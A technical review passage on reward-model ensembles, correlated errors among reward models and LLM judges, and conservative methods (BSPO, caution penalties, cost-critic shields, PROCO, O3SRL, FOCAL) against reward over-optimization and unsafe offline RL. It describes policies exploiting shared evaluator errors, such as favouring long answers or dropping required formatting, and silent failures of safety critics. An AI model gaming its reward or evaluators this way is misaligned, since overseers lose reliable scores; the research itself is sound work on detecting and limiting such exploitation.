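Penalizing disagreement relies on members disagreeing more where they are more wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this on Reddit summaries in 2022, using reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

They first used the ensemble to decide which comparisons to pay people to label. If the models disagree most where they are likely to be wrong, labels for the most disputed pairs should improve them more than labels for random pairs. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled pairs and requested a label for the one its selection rule ranked highest, up to 4,096 labels in total. Three selection rules, including one that ranked pairs by the size of the disagreement, did no better than random choice across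 five training seeds.

This could have happened even if the uncertainty estimates were good, for example if all the pairs were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore built a setting in which they knew the right answer. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. Then they trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its actual error on that pair.

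The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error, so the members could nearly agree about a pair of summaries and still be badly wrong. Yet the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, in that a summary given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. Good overall calibration therefore doesn't show that disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals its mistakes. This is partly because a 50% prediction can mean either that people are evenly split or that the model has too little data to predict their preference, and more data would help only in the second case.

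Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members similar. They noted that in earlier work on robot control and video games, researchers trained reward models from scratch and found disagreement useful for choosing what to label in about three quarters of the tasks. Google's later experiments with pretrain ensembles partly supported this explanation, since varying the pretraining helped but did not remove the exploits.

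The 2022 experiment covered one narrow task and used models that are tiny by current standards. More recent results suggest that its figures don't hold for all reward models. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that predictions with low uncertainty are far more reliable than the rest. Its models predict a distribution of scores for several attributes of an answer, and it measures disagreement across an ensemble of them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of common methods from ETH Zurich, found that model size and initialisation affect performance most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. Better uncertainty estimates on ordinary answers don't settle whether ensemble members also disagree about answers that a policy has learned to produce because every member scores them highly.

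### How correlation limits averaging

The effect of shared errors on an average follows from a short calculation, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend to the case where a policy searches for high scores. Suppose an ensemble has $J$ members, and each member's error on an answer has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, here $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

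$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With independent errors, $\rho = 0$ and the variance shrinks to $\sigma^2/J$. Otherwise it never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many members there are. The effective size of the ensemble is the number of independent members that would do equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

For five members with $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.65$, the variance of the ensemble mean is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.72$, so the effective size is $1/0.72 \approx 1.39$. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correlation of roughly 0.65 to a pair of real reward models, although they warn against reading it as the true correlation.

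Best-of-n sampling makes the problem worse, because it picks out answers with large errors. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the average errors on $n$ candidate answers, each with variance $v$ and with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any positive number $t$, the exponential of $t$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all the candidates, and each of those averages at most $e^{t^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

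$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k z_k\bigr] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t\,v}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same value also bounds how much, on average, the ensemble overrates the answer it selects. The table applies the bound to 1,000 candidates.

| Members | Effective size, $\rho = 0.65$ | Error bound, $\rho = 0.65$ | Error bound, independent errors |
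|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 3.15 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 3.04 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 1.54 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Five independent members would cut the bound by 55%, but five correlated ones cut it by only 15%. Adding more members could lower the bound by at most another 0.15. Reducing the correlation to $\rho = 0.3$ would help far more, bringing the bound down to 2.47 with five members.

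The bound also limits how much quality the selection can lose. If the ensemble scores answer A above a better answer B, A's error must exceed B's by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss compared with the best candidate is therefore at most twice the error bound, or 6.3 for five correlated members, which is loose when the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

These results fit best-of-n sampling better than reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend them to a search that proposes new candidates in response to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and remain equally well behaved given the earlier candidates and scores. A policy that has shifted toward lists because they score well violates this condition, and they say their guarantee doesn't cover full policy training.

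### Why scores can't reveal a shared error

Disagreement does not measure the risk that remains after averaging. Under the same assumptions, and if the members have no differing offsets, the expected variance of their scores around the ensemble's mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives $\sigma^2$. Part of each member's error remains after averaging and the rest cancels, but disagreement measures only the part that cancels. In the example with five members, the two parts are 0.72 and 0.28. If $\rho$ rises to 0.9, they become 0.92 and 0.08. For a given $\sigma$, a higher correlation therefore reduces disagreement while leaving more error in the average.

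An ensemble's scores can't show whether its members are all correct or all make the same error. Suppose every member gives a long answer 2 points and a short answer 0. Those may be the true values, or both answers may be worth 1, with every member overrating the long one by a point and underrating the short one by a point. The scores are the same in both cases, with zero disagreement, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish them. The same problem occurred with action C, whose cost all five cost critics greatly underestimated.

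Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Suppose a function $h$ assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers. Adding $h$ to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error gives a different account of which answers are good, and this account fits every recorded score equally well. Distinguishing between the accounts requires an assumption about how the errors arise or a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as the pair of independent measures discussed later.

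Selecting the top-scoring answer makes it more likely that the members share a large error without disagreeing more than usual. Write each error as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared and $u_j$ is specific to member $j$, with variances of 0.65 and 0.35. If 1,000 answers are equally good and the errors are normal, the top-scoring answer has an expected error, averaged across members, of about 2.75, with about 2.48 from the shared part and 0.27 from the members' own parts. The expected disagreement about this answer is still 0.28, the same as for an answer picked at random. In this model, disagreement gives no extra warning that the answer is overrated, because the average and spread of equally correlated normal errors are independent.

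Disagreement between real reward models does give some warning that a policy is exploiting them. Coste and colleagues saw disagreement grow when a policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less on how to rank the policy's summaries as training went on, particularly with a weak KL penalty. The errors specific to each member evidently grow as answers become less familiar, which the simple model leaves out. A disagreement penalty can therefore steer a policy away from exploits that work on only one or two members, but not from features that all of them overrate.

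### How correlated real models are

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. It was 1.56 for answers from one small language model and 1.49 for answers from another. The ensemble overrated the answer it ranked best of 32 by 33% less than a single reward model did in one case and 46% less in the other, but the loss of quality compared with the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons change both the number of reward models and which ones are included, so they don't isolate the effect of ensemble size.

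The effective sizes may also be too low. A fifth reward model, built on Llama, served as the reference for measuring errors, so any error in that model looks like an error that all four share. Suppose all five models had independent errors with a variance of 1. Each measured error would then have a variance of 2 and each pair a covariance of 1, which makes the apparent correlation 0.5 and the effective size 1.6. An ensemble with no shared error could therefore have produced nearly the same result.

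A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible groups from five reward models and used each group to choose among up to 32 solutions. All five together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overrated their choices less. The method of combining scores made little difference. Compared with the plain mean, the best single reward model was 2.5 points worse, a method that models shared influences was 0.8 points worse, and weighted rules were 0.8 points better, but none of these differences was statistically clear. Neither the minimum nor an uncertainty penalty stood out.

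The test could easily have missed a difference of a few points between rules. It had only 120 problems, so 0.8 points is a single problem, and the solutions came from one model with 360 million parameters that solved about 3% of problems per attempt. The same paper includes a pilot that used disagreement to choose training prompts, as Gleave and Irving had used it to choose labels. Over three training seeds, the gain was 0.023 on a held-out reward model's scale, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so it remains unclear whether choosing prompts this way helps.

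Larger studies have tested language models as judges, where a developer prompts a general-purpose model for a verdict instead of training a reward model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The study counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each question. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

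All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Kohli found that question difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. On a test closer to reward modelling, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the panel's effective size was 1.99.

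Adding judges of the same general kind therefore helped little. The first five provided 1.96 effective votes, and going from five to nine would reduce the standard deviation of the judges' average error by only about 5%, for 80% more computation. On the two-answer test, majority voting was also less accurate than the best judge alone (92.7% versus 95.5%). More elaborate ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, excluding one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another. A developer can't simply switch to the best judge, though, because identifying it requires correct answers to compare against.

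Judges from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective size fell to 1.93.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.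 A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But training a policy against an ensemble also selects for plausible wrong answers. Because more accurate models make more similar errors, replacing weak members with strong ones reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more alike. Kim and colleagues also used single models to judge other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

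Neither study involved trained reward models or answers that a policy had optimised, so their correlations can't simply be put into the error bound. The studies do show that a new member's company or architecture is a poor guide to whether it will err independently. A developer can check for independence directly by having people label a sample of the policy's current outputs and measuring how the candidate's errors correlate with those of the existing ensemble. On Kohli's figures, halving the average correlation to 0.20 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes instead of 2.2, which is more than any number of additional judges could achieve at the current correlation.

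## Whether cost limits hold when data or environment change

In control tasks, every cost critic in an ensemble can be wrong because none of them was trained on data resembling the robot's current situation. The policy may then exceed its cost limit even though the critics predicted a low cost, or it may be too cautious to do its task. A developer can notice the excess caution from the low reward, but the broken limit is easy to miss because a low predicted cost looks like success.

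### When obstacles move

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies that adapt to a new task by conditioning on a record of their earlier runs, without changing their weights. They cite earlier work on simulated diabetes control, where policies that met a safety constraint in training violated it on new simulated patients.

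Their shield checks candidate actions while the robot acts. Four cost critics predict the future cost of each candidate, and the shield compares the highest prediction with the remaining budget, which is the cost limit minus the cost so far in the run. An action within the budget keeps its full weight. An action that exceeds it by $x$ has its weight multiplied by $e^{-x}$. Suppose the remaining budget is 3. If the highest predictions for two equally likely actions are 2 and 5, their weights are 1 and 0.14, so the robot still takes the second action about 12% of the time. If every candidate exceeds the budget by the same amount, the weights are equal and the shield has no effect. A stricter version that removes all candidates over the budget gave similar results on most tasks.

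In three navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were near the centre during training and near the edges in the tests. The robot couldn't sense them from a distance, so it had to learn their positions over several runs. The change was milder in two running tasks, where the tests used new target speeds from the same range as in training.

| Task | Change in the tests | Limits tested | Average cost without shield | Average cost with shield |
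|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Layout | 1 to 15 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| SafetyPoint | Layout | 10 to 50 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| SafetyCar | Layout | 10 to 50 | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| SafetyAnt | Target speed | 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | Target speed | 0 to 5 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

With the shield, average cost exceeded the limit only when the limit was close to zero. But for SafetyPoint and SafetyCar, the average costs in the table are less than half the lowest limit even without the shield, so these two tasks provide little evidence of whether the shield can enforce a tight limit.

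The averages for these two tasks also leave out the first runs, in which the shielded robot incurred more cost than the unshielded one. A separate comparison across cost limits included the whole adaptation period, and there the shield reduced average cost by only 2.1% and 1.0%. The early costs probably come from silent failures, because the critics receive no evidence that an obstacle has moved until the robot's record contains a collision with it. Later low-cost runs can offset these early costs, since the limit applies to the average over all runs.

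Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the critics' predictions were consistent from one step to the next. The predicted cost of an action should be at least the cost of that step plus the predicted cost from the next state onwards. The highest of the four predictions met this condition in about 90% of steps for SafetyPoint, SafetyCar and SafetyAnt, but only 72% for SafeDarkRoom and 71% for SafetyHalfCheetah.

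Compared with the mean of the four critics, the maximum raised the pass rate from 79% to 90% for SafetyCar but lowered it from 93% to 90% for SafetyPoint. The maximum can change the pass rate in either direction because it raises the predictions for both the current state and the next one. Suppose all four critics predict 6 for the current action and the step has a cost of 1. If they predict 3, 3, 3 and 9 for the next state, the mean passes (6 is more than 1 + 4.5) but the maximum fails (6 is less than 1 + 9). Passing also doesn't show that the predictions are right, because critics that predict zero everywhere pass at every step until the robot hits something.

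SafetyHalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is the clearest case of excess caution. The shield cut the runner's average cost by 81% but also cut its return by 39%. The researchers trained a model of the environment alongside the critics, and its errors on this task were about five times as large as on any other. Kwon and colleagues suggest that these errors made the shield more conservative.

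The link is uncertain because the shield doesn't use that model to choose actions, and the model's errors changed the predicted cost less on this task than on any other, though the scales differ between tasks. The target speeds were also within the training range, so the caution wasn't a response to an unusually large shift.

The paper includes a bound on how far a run can exceed its limit, but the bound adds up the errors at every step, so an error of 0.05 per step over 200 steps would allow an excess of 10. Kwon and colleagues say their analysis doesn't certify that the shielded policy is safe.

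Older work on classifiers suggests that ensembles should help under distribution shift but not solve the problem. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on networks including ResNet-50. As they corrupted the test images more heavily, every method's confidence estimates became less reliable. Ensembles held up best on most measures, and about five members seemed to be enough. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues reported that newer image classifiers lost less calibration under shift. Neither result transfers directly to cost critics, which learn partly from their own predictions and have no correct label for each input.

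### When the log contains no violations

Critics trained on a log without violations agree because every observed cost is zero, so predicting zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. Suppose a critic starts by predicting 5 in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no observed costs to add, each round of training multiplies its predictions by 0.99, so they fall to 4.95 after one round and about 0.0002 after 1,000. Critics with other random seeds start from different values but also approach zero.

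Then, as in the navigation tasks with rare costs, neither the critics' highest estimate nor their disagreement signals the risk. The Lagrange multiplier falls to zero, so the policy maximises reward alone.

A conservative loss still produces some caution, but not about danger. If we set the target to zero in the formula for the conservative critic, what remains is

$$Q_C(a) = \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)} - 1\right).$$

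The estimated cost now depends only on how often the policy takes an action compared with how often that action appears in the log. Suppose a robot near an obstacle can swerve away from it or cut close to it. Each action makes up 5% of the log, and the policy takes each one 25% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, both get an estimated cost of 4. If cutting close earns more reward, the policy will learn to prefer it.

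A log without violations can also contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and able to brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a wall, it will crash whatever the driver does, even though it hasn't crashed yet. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that robot operators often stop a recording just before a collision, so such states are recorded as safe.

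The PROCO method derives its cost function from a verbal description of the constraint. A language model receives this description and the meaning of each state variable, then writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the constraint. The researchers test whether the function flags every one of up to 100 recorded unsafe steps, and whether the share of safe data it flags falls within a chosen range. If the function fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again.

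PROCO also trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state. It simulates short runs of the current policy from states in the log, adding random noise to the actions, and keeps the runs that the cost function marks as unsafe. A stricter cost function helps because simulated runs reach an unsafe state sooner, before the models' prediction errors build up.

The critic then learns to predict the worst state ahead instead of the total future cost. If $h(s)$ is a negative number for safe states and a positive one for unsafe states, its target for a simulated step is

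$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Bigl\{h(s),\ \max_{s'} V_h(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $V_h$ is the critic's prediction for a state if the policy acts as safely as it can, and $s'$ ranges over the next states that the ensemble predicts. Suppose safe states have a value of −1 and unsafe ones 25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a safe state from which every action leads straight to a violation gets a value of 24.74, and a state one step earlier gets 24.48. The warning therefore reaches states from which a violation is unavoidable. Without simulated violations, every value would be −1.

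Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the logs of 17 simulated tasks and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. They report costs rather than violation rates, and a policy passed if its average cost per run was at most 10, although the stated aim was no violations. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Average cost | With PROCO | Tasks passed | With PROCO | Average reward | With PROCO |
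|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 107 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 50 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 70 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

FISOR learns which states still allow a safe continuation, so it depends heavily on examples of unsafe behavior. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran it on logs that included violations. Its average cost was 2.6, below the limit of 10, on a task in which a car must press buttons. When Xue and colleagues tested it on the same task using logs without violations, its average cost was 280.

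Two simpler baselines also failed. A method with a conservative cost critic averaged 126, as one would expect if its loss penalised unfamiliarity instead of danger. Copying the violation-free data averaged 44 and passed no task, probably because the filtered data still showed how to approach a hazard and small copying errors then led the policy into it.

With PROCO, many failures showed up as lost reward instead of going unnoticed. Average reward fell by half or more for all three methods, and with CAPS the simulated HalfCheetah had zero cost and zero reward because it barely ran. Some of the lost reward had come from violations, so any safe policy would have to give it up. In one task, where a robot runs along a circle between two boundaries, FISOR with PROCO did about as well as FISOR trained on many extra violations.

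The method still uses some recorded violations. The researchers kept 100 unsafe steps per task to check the cost function, and safety was poor when they skipped the checks. Of the language models tested, GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, but DeepSeek R1 produced less safe policies. If a hazard is missing from both the description and the 100 steps, the cost function will probably miss it, and the hazard will then count as harmless in every simulated run.

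### When the limit is stricter than the recorded behaviour

Many logs contain violations, but a new policy may have to be much safer than the behaviour they record. Keswani and colleagues trained a policy to copy whole logs from eight simulated tasks. Its average cost was about 53 per run, more than ten times the limit of 5.

When Chemingui and colleagues tried to remedy this by copying only the runs that met the limit, the resulting policies broke the limit on seven of the same eight tasks, with average costs between 5.8 and 24. The recorded runs may already have been close to the limit, leaving no room for copying errors.

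O3SRL keeps all the data and, every ten training steps, chooses the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ from five values between 0 and 5. It favours multipliers that give the current policy a low value of $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, where $J_R$ is the policy's reward, $J_C$ is its cost and $d$ is the cost limit. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 50 at a cost of 15, and the limit is 5. The objective is then 50 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0 at $\lambda = 5$, so O3SRL picks 5 more often. If the cost falls to 3, the objective is still 50 at $\lambda = 0$ but rises to 60 at $\lambda = 5$, so O3SRL picks 0 more often.

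O3SRL's defence against unfamiliar actions comes from its underlying algorithm, TD3+BC, which penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions. TD3+BC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. O3SRL subtracts cost from reward before training the critics, so the lower estimate is cautious about both. With separate cost critics, the lower estimate would be the less cautious one. O3SRL avoids a separate procedure for estimating each policy's cost, but it uses the critics' values to choose the multiplier $\lambda$. If the critics understate cost, it could choose a $\lambda$ that is too low.

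O3SRL's average cost was within the limit of 5 on all eight tasks. On seven further tasks with a limit of 10, it stayed within the limit on six and averaged 13.1 on the other.

These averages hide some failures. On a task with a simulated drone, O3SRL's cost over three training runs averaged 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. A developer who trained only one policy could have gotten the one that exceeded the limit.

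Whether O3SRL meets the cost limit also depends on the maximum multiplier. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, it broke the limit on five of the eight tasks, with an average cost of 67 on one of them. With a maximum of 10, it met the limit on all eight but usually earned less reward. Chemingui and colleagues object to a fixed multiplier because choosing one would typically require trying the policy in the real environment. The same objection applies to their maximum, since the log alone wouldn't have shown that 2 was too low.

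Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, trains two critics to predict the worst state ahead, as PROCO does, and takes the higher prediction. It trains the policy without a multiplier. In states where a safe continuation seems possible, the policy learns to increase reward, and in the others it learns to reduce the predicted violation. A penalty always keeps it close to the recorded actions. When the robot acts, FOCAL samples several candidate actions, discards those the critics predict to be unsafe, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest predicted violation.

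FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks tested, with limits of 5 or 10. But its training aims to avoid every violation and doesn't use the limit, so relaxing the limit would not change the policy. On the tasks where a car must press buttons, FOCAL earned rewards of only −0.01 and 0.00 but still had average costs of 7.2 and 9.1, so a policy can fail at its task without being especially safe. On another task, its average cost was 0.65 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.10. By the same reasoning as for the drone, one of the three training runs must have had a cost of nearly twice the limit.

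How the policy learns from the critics can matter as much as the critics themselves. A common approach trains the policy to copy recorded actions, weighting each one by $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the alternatives and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 0.5$, overestimating $A$ by 1 multiplies the weight by 7.4, so a few errors can dominate training. When Keswani and colleagues used this rule in FOCAL without changing the critics, the policy exceeded its limit at several points during training on both tasks shown, whereas it stayed below the limit with FOCAL's own rule.

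A limit can also change after training. QPT, the transformer-based method from Hu and colleagues, accepts a new limit without retraining because the limit is one of the policy's inputs. It proposes actions for several combinations of target reward and target cost, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the target. With a limit of 10, its average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks.

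QPT's critics provide weaker protection than this result suggests. QPT trains two cost critics but uses the lower of their predictions in the targets, so its safety probably comes more from the policy's imitation of the data. Hu and colleagues also measured the cost of each configuration before choosing which to report. They chose the one with the highest reward among those that met the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none did. A hospital or power company with only logged data couldn't make that choice without first trying each policy on the real system.

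The researchers measured each policy's cost over 20 simulated runs for all four offline methods, which is too few to reveal rare, severe failures. If a policy fails in 1% of its runs, 82% of 20-run tests would record no failure.

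## How the two approaches compare on the same test

A policy can stay within a limit by doing almost nothing, so a comparison of defences has to measure both what each one prevents and what it gives up. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used the same gold model to evaluate two kinds of reward-model ensemble, a KL penalty and a new conservative objective. They argue that ensembles and KL penalties also change the scores of familiar answers, where the reward model is reliable, which reduces quality for no benefit.

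### Lowering the value of unsupported text

Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), treats each token (a word or part of one) as an action and the text so far as the state. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)$ be the probability of token $a$ after text $s$ in the answers that trained the reward model. The target for a token's value is then

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr] & \text{if } \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

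where $s'$ is the text with the new token added and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest total reward possible. An unsupported token gets the worst possible value whatever the reward model thinks of the finished answer. Tokens that tend to lead to unsupported ones also lose value. If the policy uses only supported tokens, BSPO leaves their values unchanged.

Dai and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind keep improving the policy until it is the best one, as measured by the learned reward, that uses only supported tokens. The proof therefore does not protect against a reward model that misjudges supported text.

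To estimate $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the reward model keeps its next-token prediction layer, which is trained on the preference data along with the score. This adds very little memory or computation. In practice, a token counts as unsupported if its estimated probability is 0.0001 or less, and its value is set by a constant of −15.

The test for support identifies answers that the reward model scores less accurately. In three PPO runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the policy's answer was fully supported, and on 58% to 62% when it was not. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so some of this gap may reflect how far the policy had been optimised.

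BSPO judges familiarity one token at a time, so it can accept an answer that is very unlikely as a whole. An answer of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.01 is fully supported, even though the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-200}$. BSPO would also do little about the lists in Google's dialogue experiment. Lists were common enough in the preference data that a token opening one would usually be far above the threshold.

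### Results against ensembles and a KL penalty

The policy was Alpaca-7B. The gold model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, labelled 30,000 pairs to train reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four members that differed only in their random seed, and used either the minimum score or the variance penalty.

At all three sizes, BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods overoptimized. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse. When Dai and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels for the 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, every method did worse, but BSPO still did best.

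Answers grew almost to the maximum length with the variance penalty, as they did with a single unprotected reward model, but were shorter when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores. A plausible explanation for the growth under the variance penalty is that all four members scored longer answers higher, which left little variance to penalise.

A second experiment used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. The reward models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on an existing preference dataset. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

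| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Using the ensemble's minimum reward prevented most of the decline but gained almost nothing over the starting model. In a direct comparison after 158 steps, BSPO's answers beat the minimum-reward policy's answers 56.8% of the time. The published win rates have no error bars, and this experiment left out the variance penalty and the KL penalty.

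The ensembles may also have been weaker than necessary because their members differed only in their random seed. The description of these ensembles doesn't include the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues' ensembles needed, while the published BSPO algorithm has one. The experiment therefore shows that BSPO beats a basic ensemble, but not that it beats the best available one.

### Caution in best-of-n sampling

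Best-of-n sampling trains no policy, so a conservative method has to change the score that selects the answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network, the predictor. It learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, $T(x,y)$, from ordinary answers that the policy has written. This requires prompts but no labels. The predictor $P$ is accurate on answers like those it learned from and makes larger errors on others, so its error can serve as a penalty:

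$$\text{score} = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2.$$

Curiosity-based exploration algorithms use the same kind of error as a bonus for visiting new states. Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty instead, in a method they call caution.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each question in three sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard). An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project chose among them. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

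| Answer chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus predictor error | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest predictor error | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which is mainly evidence that this reward model was poor on those questions.

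The headline gain of 15.5% compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at 512 answers. When both use 512 answers, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%. The paper also describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with more answers, but its table shows a fall from 82.6% to 81.1%.

Some of the gain comes from formatting. The prompt required the model to put its final number after a special marker, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that left the marker out. Typical answers include it, so the penalty removes many badly formatted answers, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A simple format check might have achieved part of the improvement.

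Accuracy also depends on $\lambda$, and in this test $\lambda = 1$ means ignoring the reward entirely. On GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy was 72.5% at $\lambda = 0.2$, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Using a predictor trained to match a randomly initialised network, the usual choice in exploration, gave at most 74.9% with 512 answers. A more powerful predictor didn't help either. One version halved the training error but lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2%, probably because it also learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers.

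The main comparisons don't include an ensemble, which Yu and colleagues consider too expensive for most developers. The results show that the conservative objective improves on a single reward model, but not whether it would outperform an ensemble of five.

The accompanying theorem assumes a much simpler setting. Each answer is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a linear function of a few of its features. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. The predictor is trained only on data in which the irrelevant features are absent, so its error measures how strongly they are present. With enough candidates and a suitable $\lambda$, the cautious choice falls short of the best candidate by only a small fraction of that candidate's true reward.

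If the relevant and irrelevant features are independent, plain best-of-n keeps improving with more candidates, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation with independent noise. It gets a fixed share of the best possible improvement,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{Var}(Z)/\mathrm{Var}(X)}},$$

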